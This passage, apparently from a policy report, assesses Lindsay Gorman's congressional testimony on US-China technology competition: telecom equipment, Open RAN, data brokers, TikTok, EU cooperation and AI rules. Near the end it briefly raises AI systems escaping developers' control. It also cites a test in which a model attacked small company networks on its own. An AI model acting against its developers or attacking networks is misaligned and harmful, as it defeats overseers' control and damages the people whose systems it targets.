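Members spent much of the hearing on a funding shortfall in the "rip and replace" programme. A 2020 law required American carriers to remove equipment made by Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, and promised to reimburse them. The programme was $3.08 billion short, according to the Competitive Carriers Association's *Statement* (2024). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, said providers in her state had received $14 million and needed more than $56 million, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Addressing 'Rip and Replace' Shortfall Takes Center Stage at E&C Committee Hearing* (2024). Matsui (2024), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, said the equipment was still running in nearly every state.

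Gorman mentioned the programme only in passing. In December 2024, Congress covered the shortfall by letting the FCC borrow the money and repay it from a spectrum auction. Politico called this "a big security win". It was mainly a win for the carriers and committee members who had pressed for it.

Gorman was more concerned about the countries that still buy from Huawei. Chinese suppliers provided more than half of the 5G equipment installed in Europe in 2022. She told members that many poorer countries cannot afford the alternatives, because Huawei has only two main competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. The US government had tried to address this with financing, for example by committing up to $500 million to a Vodafone-led network in Ethiopia that would use no Huawei or ZTE equipment.

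Her other answer was Open RAN, radio network equipment built to open interfaces so that an operator can mix suppliers. In theory, this lets small companies compete for part of a network without building all of it. Singleton warned that Chinese companies were also influencing the technology from within the O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications. All three of China's big mobile operators belong to it, and he counted at least 16 members with public links to China's security apparatus. Membership may give Chinese firms a say in how everyone's equipment works, though it does not put Chinese components in an American network.

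So far the market has been a bigger obstacle to Open RAN than Chinese influence. AT&T awarded its Open RAN contract, worth up to $14 billion, to Ericsson in December 2023. EchoStar, the American company that built a new national network on the technology, agreed in 2025 to sell much of its spectrum and began to shut the network down. Congress put $1.5 billion into a fund for Open RAN and similar technology in 2022, but the fund has not yet produced a supplier that can compete with Huawei on price.

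For 6G, Gorman wanted Congress to fund international research centres modelled on Finland's 6Genesis programme, make more radio spectrum available quickly, and sustain the allied forums that were coordinating on standards. Congress later moved some way towards her position on spectrum. In July 2025 it restored the FCC's power to hold auctions, which had lapsed in March 2023, and ordered the government to find 800 megahertz to sell. In December 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum on winning the 6G race. Matsui had to reintroduce her task force bill in 2025.

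Gorman also wanted the Director of National Intelligence to assess the security of 6G designs, and Congress to set timetables for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. This was sensible advice, because engineers can build protection into a network far more cheaply before its standards are fixed. The move to post-quantum encryption was already under way. President Biden had set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems, and the government published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. Congress does not appear to have ordered the 6G assessment.

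### Connected devices

Faster networks connect more devices, and each device gives intruders another way in. Gorman's main example was a car that plans routes and warms the house before its owner gets home, but also collects data on visits to the doctor and where the children play soccer. She proposed mandatory security standards and breach notification for connected devices, and incentives for companies that buy from certified suppliers.

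In March 2024 the FCC approved the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for consumer devices that meet a security standard. Pallone (2024) had described the scheme as a proposal in January, so it was under way before Gorman testified. The label does little about the cheapest devices, because their makers can go without it. Presidential orders in 2025 strengthened the scheme by directing agencies to require the mark on consumer devices they buy from January 2027. But UL Solutions, the safety-testing company chosen to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began investigating its ties to China.

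The Commerce Department was much stricter with cars. In January 2025 it issued a rule banning Chinese and Russian software for connectivity and automated driving starting with model year 2027, and connectivity hardware starting with model year 2030. The rule is closer to Gorman's argument about dependence than to her proposals for devices, because it excludes suppliers by nationality and sets no general security standard.

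When she returned to the subcommittee in July 2026, Gorman said that American policy "has largely not kept pace with the threats". That is too harsh a judgment of policy on Chinese equipment, where the government has done a great deal, but a fair one of policy on device security in general. She also gave a new reason to expect more surveillance. Developers want AI that can act in the physical world, and they may seek video of cleaners, soldiers and factory workers doing their jobs to train it. At a March 2026 hearing, an executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics argued that a hijacked robot is worse than other hijacked devices because it can move around and break things (House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026)). His company competes with Chinese robot makers, but the point holds for robots from any country.

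Congress has moved slowly on the related question of how AI affects network security. A bill considered at Gorman's 2026 hearing would order a study of the question, and the subcommittee advanced the bill in September, according to APCO International's *House Subcommittee Advances Bill to Study Impacts of AI* (2026).

### Data brokers and a privacy law

China can learn where people go without hacking their phones, because data brokers collect and sell location data. Gorman wanted a federal privacy law that started by regulating these brokers. They would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pay an annual fee, disclose foreign ties and face limits on what they could sell without consent. She also proposed keeping biometric data from certain foreign buyers and giving small businesses tax credits to help them pay for security.

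Two months later Congress passed a narrower measure, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024 as part of a package. It forbids brokers to sell sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control, but does not require registration, fees or consent. A broker might still sell to a buyer elsewhere who passes the data on. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 tries to prevent this by requiring contracts that forbid resale. The rule also restricts direct bulk transfers to China, with thresholds starting at 100 people for human genomes and 1,000 for biometric identifiers.

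The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in late 2026. The most serious recent attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act, failed in June 2024 when House leaders objected and the committee cancelled its vote. Lawmakers have argued for years over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. A bill depends on resolving both questions, but Gorman took no position on either in her statement. About twenty states have passed their own privacy laws, so Americans' protection from data brokers depends partly on where they live.

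### TikTok and the general problem of autocratic apps

Gorman had testified about apps to the Senate in January 2024. She used the term "autocratic apps" for internet platforms whose owners answer to an authoritarian government, and her main example was TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. "TikTok and Huawei are not one-offs," she wrote. She wanted Congress to pass a general framework for judging such platforms by risk, and she wanted allies to develop one together. Lewis similarly warned in February that pursuing companies one at a time leads to piecemeal solutions.

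Senator Warner, Gorman's former employer, had already introduced a similar bill, the RESTRICT Act, in March 2023. Gorman did not mention the bill, which would have let the Commerce Department review and ban technology from six adversary countries. It stalled after critics on the left and right objected that its powers were too broad.

Congress instead passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, in the same April 2024 package as the data broker law. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business, after which app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for carrying the app. It also lets the president designate other large apps controlled from the four adversary countries if they pose a significant threat. This power resembles Gorman's framework, but it applies only to apps with certain ownership, and Congress gave the president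 few criteria for weighing the risk. Her testimony is unlikely to have been the origin of the act. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi, who wrote the bill, had proposed banning TikTok in December 2022, and Rodgers, in *Chair Rodgers Opening Statement at Full Committee Business Meeting*, traced her committee's work to a March 2023 hearing with TikTok's chief executive.

Civil liberties groups objected that the law would silence Americans. People use TikTok to speak and to hear others, and the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive even foreign propaganda since 1965. Some members of Congress had complained about the videos TikTok promoted, suggesting they disliked the content as well as the owner. Defenders replied that the law regulates ownership, leaves users free to say the same things under a new owner, and has a precedent in old limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters.

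The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. It assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans was a good enough reason for the law and was unrelated to content. It did not rely on the danger that Beijing might covertly shape what users see. Gorman had stressed that danger in her January statement, warning of an election season in which Americans got their news from a platform "whose parent company answers to the CCP".

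Some evidence supports the data argument, since ByteDance admitted in 2022 that employees had used TikTok data to track journalists. The government never publicly showed that Beijing had manipulated TikTok's American feed. A privacy law would have been a less restrictive way to protect the data, but it would not have removed ByteDance's access or Beijing's power over ByteDance. Gorman made much the same point when she wrote that data privacy alone cannot solve technology espionage.

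President Trump declined to enforce the law for a year while he arranged a sale. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American data and content moderation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX own 15 per cent each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, just under the law's 20 per cent threshold for foreign control. ByteDance also kept the advertising and shopping businesses and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which is retraining it on American data. The law bars the two sides from cooperating on the algorithm's operation, so the deal's legality depends on whether the licence counts as cooperation. Trump has certified that the deal complies.

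Other Chinese apps almost immediately gave Gorman's wider point some support. In the week TikTok was due to shut down, many of its American users moved to RedNote, an app run from Shanghai, and later that month DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. No president is publicly known to have used the power to designate either app.

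## Work with allies, shared analysis and rules for AI

Most of what Gorman asked for on chips, networks and apps depended on allies' cooperation. On 15 June 2023, she told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, why she expected Europe to cooperate. According to the commission's *Europe-China Relations; Convergence and Divergence in Transatlantic Cooperation* (2023), Europe produces nearly a quarter of the world's GDP, and its approach to China affects how far American policies can reach.

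### Was Europe moving towards the American position?

In her written statement, *The United States, Europe, and China*, Gorman (2023) said that the direction on technology competition with China was "unequivocally that of convergence". Her main evidence was a March 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who proposed "de-risking", or reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending trade. Gorman compared the speech with the strategy of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The Commission and the Biden administration both wanted to strengthen their own industries, protect sensitive technology and work with partners, and both were considering similar controls on exports and investment. She noted in passing that von der Leyen had not named the United States as one of those partners.

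Two strategies can agree in general terms and still lead to different policies. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who testified alongside Gorman, wrote that the EU meant something narrower by de-risking, mainly securing raw materials for its green industries. Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that many Europeans saw the American chip controls as an attempt to keep China down. In her organisation's poll of 11 EU countries, 62 per cent of respondents wanted to stay neutral in a conflict over Taiwan and 23 per cent wanted to support the United States. Both statements are in the commission's hearing transcript, *Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023).

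García-Herrero also gave better evidence for convergence than Gorman did. She argued that Europe had its own reasons for hardening its policy: a trade deficit with China that reached $418 billion in 2022, Chinese competition with German manufacturers, Beijing's block on Lithuanian exports, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A policy adopted for these reasons could survive a dispute between Europe and the United States.

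Gorman conceded three differences between the United States and Europe. Americans organised their technology policy around competition with China, while Europeans saw less of a zero-sum game and wanted an independent position. Many Europeans distrusted the United States, especially its technology companies. The EU preferred rules that name no country, such as its data protection law, whereas Washington had moved faster on export controls and investment screening. Gorman thought Americans should copy the European approach in a privacy law, but she also thought Europeans were discovering its limits in 5G. By García-Herrero's count, Huawei was present in 19 member states, and only a third of members had banned Chinese components from their 5G networks.

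Commissioner Randall Schriver suggested that Europe was more interested in cooperating on innovation than on defensive measures, and Gorman agreed. She added that Brussels had trouble building defensive tools for 27 member states, which do most of the screening themselves. García-Herrero cited a Chinese investment in Hamburg's port, which went ahead even though the EU's coordinating committee had opposed it.

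Europe has kept moving in the direction Gorman described. Fehér (2025), in *Convergence and divergence in US and EU policies on China*, found that the EU had become steadily firmer, especially since 2023, though more slowly than the United States. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring the removal of high-risk suppliers from critical networks, which it had previously only recommended. Washington, meanwhile, loosened its own controls on chips. Gorman was too hopeful that two years' work would turn "side-by-side alignment" into joint policy.

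She was more cautious about European industrial policy. The EU wanted to double its share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, which would mean quadrupling output, and she reported that many people doubted it could. The EU's auditors also doubted it in April 2025, citing a forecast of 11.7 per cent.

### Who writes the standards, and who shares the data

Commissioner Michael Wessel asked whether American officials were able to compete in the bodies that write technical standards. A company that gets its patents into a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses it, and its rivals may have to redesign their products. Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations, the panel's third witness, had found that China took five of nine new leadership posts in two of the main international bodies in 2022. Those posts help China decide what gets standardised and when.

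Gorman still wanted companies to lead. She thought China had succeeded mainly in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where governments vote, and she pointed out that an American now headed it. She wanted Washington to watch for abuse and help smaller firms take part, without sending officials to "duke it out". Earlier in the session, however, Rühlig had told another commissioner that companies with large commercial interests in China might not defend national security, so governments probably needed to take part themselves. He also said that many firms regard the UN agency as secondary and do the important technical work in private bodies; if he is right, Gorman was wrong to focus on the UN agency.

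She favoured a Japanese idea called "data free flow with trust", under which democracies share data freely with one another and carefully with rivals. García-Herrero said that Chinese companies collect data from solar panels installed in Europe and use it to monitor, repair and improve the panels. She doubted that allied manufacturers could compete if each country kept its data at home.

Carolyn Bartholomew, who chaired the commission, asked whether such a scheme would discourage limits on how much data companies collect. Gorman answered that collection would need separate rules. She also suggested that members could agree not to use shared data for purposes such as scoring citizens.

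### Three approaches to AI regulation

The European Parliament had voted for its version of the EU AI Act the day before Gorman testified. She described how the act sorts AI systems by risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the act bans systems for social scoring, manipulating behaviour, and identifying people remotely in real time.
- **High risk:** developers must assess a system before selling it and throughout its life. This covers products such as cars, toys and medical devices, and uses such as policing, education and access to benefits.
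- **Limited risk:** systems such as chatbots must meet transparency rules.
- **Minimal risk:** most applications face no new obligations.

The act has separate provisions for general-purpose AI, including large language models. The US standards agency had a framework that also sorted AI by risk, and the White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". Gorman pointed out that neither was binding.

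China's internet regulator had published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The rules required systems to reflect "socialist core values", held providers responsible for what their systems produced, and made them apply for a security assessment. Gorman thought Beijing also cared about competitiveness but mainly feared losing control of information.

In her comparison, China already had binding rules for synthetic media, while the EU was still negotiating its act and the United States had only guidance. The important difference between democracies and autocracies is therefore what their rules protect, not whether the rules are binding. For this reason, Gorman wanted Washington to find areas where allies could agree on a "high-standards democratic offer to third countries". She told the commission that the offer need not exclude countries between democracy and autocracy, and that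 it should let poorer countries own their data.

She gave privacy-protecting AI and content authentication as two examples of technology that could be part of the offer. She also promoted privacy-protecting AI to the select committee the following month. Content authentication attaches a record to an image or video so that viewers can check where it came from and whether someone has altered it. However, she noted that China already required watermarks on AI-generated content. Because censors can use a label to trace satirists, just as voters can use it to spot fakes, the offer's democratic character would have to come from rules about who can use the information.

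No such joint offer followed. China's final rules, issued in July 2023, kept the requirement on socialist values but exempted systems that providers do not offer to the public. The EU act became law in 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models that August. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for products. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025. His administration's export programme offers other countries American AI systems without a shared set of rules.

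### Free expression and the risks she left out

Gorman worried that the debate about AI was neglecting free expression. The image generator Midjourney blocked pictures of Xi Jinping while allowing satire of other leaders. Its chief executive, David Holz, had written that "political satire in China is pretty not-okay" and that Chinese people's access to the tool mattered more. The block applied a Chinese political limit to users everywhere, though they could easily get around it at first and Midjourney was only one company. A risk assessment of deepfakes would not necessarily catch such a limit.

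She said that such questions should not "receive a pass" amid the attention to deepfakes, algorithmic harms and "the threat of AI-driven extinction". Two weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. Her mention of extinction was the closest Gorman came in her written statement to the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. She did not assess the danger or propose anything to reduce it.

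The omission matters for her wider argument because an American lead in AI helps against misuse by China, but if developers cannot control their own systems, a lead helps only if they use the time to make those systems safer. In that case, Washington may also have reason to cooperate with Beijing on testing.

By July 2026 she wanted binding rules. In *Protecting Communications Networks and Improving Connectivity*, Gorman (2026) asked Congress for "mandatory, tailored obligations" on the testing, development and deployment of the most powerful models. She called two parts of a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a strong starting point. Her reason was cybersecurity, and she cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own. She also warned that AI agents with permission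 to run programs on a device give intruders a new way in. Both concerns were about attackers, and she still did not discuss an AI system acting against its developers' wishes.

She also proposed a three-tier scheme for Chinese AI models. Congress would ban them from government work, offer tax credits and faster security reviews to companies in sensitive fields that chose alternatives, and have regulators publish guidelines for everyone else. The scheme borrows the EU's idea of matching rules to risk but applies it by country of origin, which the EU had tried to avoid.

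### The Trade and Technology Council

Gorman's main institutional request in June 2023 was for Congress to fund the Trade and Technology Council for five to ten years through a line in the foreign operations budget. She repeated the request in January and February 2024 and added the Quad, the group of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. She had worked on both, and in the Quad she led the American side of a project to identify important technologies early. She argued that cooperation takes time to build and that steady funding would protect it from "changing political winds".

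Critics thought the TTC was slow and had no power to make binding decisions. The law firm Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *U.S.-EU Collaboration on Trade Issues Has Yet to Yield Substantial Deliverables* made this complaint after the council's fourth meeting, two weeks before Gorman testified. She replied that "the enthusiasm level matters" and that new international bodies take time even when leaders support them. She also listed results, including a joint roadmap on measuring AI risks, recommendations on smart grids and a study of AI's effect on labour. The EU had copied the format for a council with India.

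Enthusiasm is weak evidence that a body works, particularly when it comes from someone who helped set it up. The council produced modest results, none of which required either government to change a law. Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, offered a more realistic defence in Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC*. He said the most important thing about the council was that it existed at all, after the standstill of Trump's first term.

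The EU-US Trade and Technology Council did not survive Trump's return to office. It last met in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, where, Eunews reported, the two sides promised only to reflect on possible ways forward. The Polish Institute of International Affairs expected the new administration to ignore the council without formally abolishing it (*Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*). The European Commission's *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community!* now describes the format as "no longer active" and gives 30 September 2026 as the closing date for its online forum.

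Congress does not appear to have created the budget line, which could have paid for staff. The money would probably not have saved the council, though, because Congress could not have made a president's cabinet want to attend. Congress also had no formal role in approving what the council produced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council*.

The Quad has lasted longer. Its foreign ministers met in July 2025, kept emerging technology as one of their four priorities and started a project on critical minerals. The leaders' summit that India was due to host that year did not take place.

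### Disputes over European rules

Gorman had called European rules that name no country "fertile ground" for partnership, but they became a source of conflict. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to very large platforms of any nationality, but most of them are American. In April 2025 the EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States over his role in regulating online platforms. Breton had attended the council's last meeting, and Gorman had quoted him approvingly in her June 2023 statement.

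Tariffs added to the strain. In February 2026, EU lawmakers suspended work on approving a trade deal with the United States after the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. Lange said they wanted clarity (Bloomberg Government, *EU Halts US Trade Deal as Tariff Turmoil Creates Uncertainty*, 2026).

In July 2026 Gorman no longer asked for money for the TTC or the Quad. She wanted to revive a contact group on 6G standards within a separate telecommunications coalition, and to build open-source AI with allies through Pax Silica, a group the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. She also urged Congress to "rebuild tech trust". Europeans were debating whether Washington had a "kill switch" that could cut off American technology, and she feared they would buy elsewhere. Their worry closely resembles the one she raises about Chinese suppliers. She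 did not say how Congress could reassure them.

### Measuring the competition

Gorman wanted two new centres to supply better information. One, a US-EU centre she proposed in June 2023, would measure how much technology leaks to China, including through theft. She said Europeans poorly understood the scale of the problem. Her examples included a former employee in China who took data from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and a hacking campaign that targeted about 30 companies and stole designs for fighter jets, missiles and solar equipment.

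Gorman's model for a joint centre was the private commission that estimated intellectual property theft at $300 billion. The commission's estimate was rough, which makes it a poor model for measurement. A joint centre could produce a better figure if companies reported their losses, but many do not know what hackers have taken or do not want investors to find out.

*National Security Challenges*, Gorman's (2024) Senate statement, proposed the other centre, a National Technology Competitiveness Analysis Center. It would forecast which technologies will matter, find chokepoints, and estimate how a new control would affect American companies and how quickly China could replace what it lost. The centre would sit in the Commerce Department, report to the secretary's office and have a looser link to the intelligence agencies. It would draw on the national laboratories, the Pentagon and industry.

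A team inside it would run economic wargames, with some players acting for Washington and others for Beijing. Gorman took the idea from Daleep Singh, a former White House official, who had told the same committee that economic policy needed the kind of wargaming the Pentagon does. In October 2025 China answered American export restrictions with broad controls on rare earths, and Washington then suspended its new rule on companies owned by listed firms. A wargame might have led officials to plan for that response before they issued the rule.

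Putting the centre in Commerce might put pressure on its analysts to support whatever the secretary had already decided, because the department both promotes and restricts American exports. The National Counterterrorism Center, one of Gorman's models, is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and is separate from most of the agencies that act on its work.

Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced a similar proposal, the Global Technology Leadership Act, in June 2023, seven months before Gorman's Senate testimony. It would have set up an office to compare American technology with that of rivals, but Congress did not pass it. In November 2025 the commission that had heard Gorman recommended a larger body, a single economic statecraft agency that would include BIS and the Treasury's sanctions office. Congress has not created that agency, which would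 bring enforcement together, or Gorman's centre, which would have advised the existing agencies.
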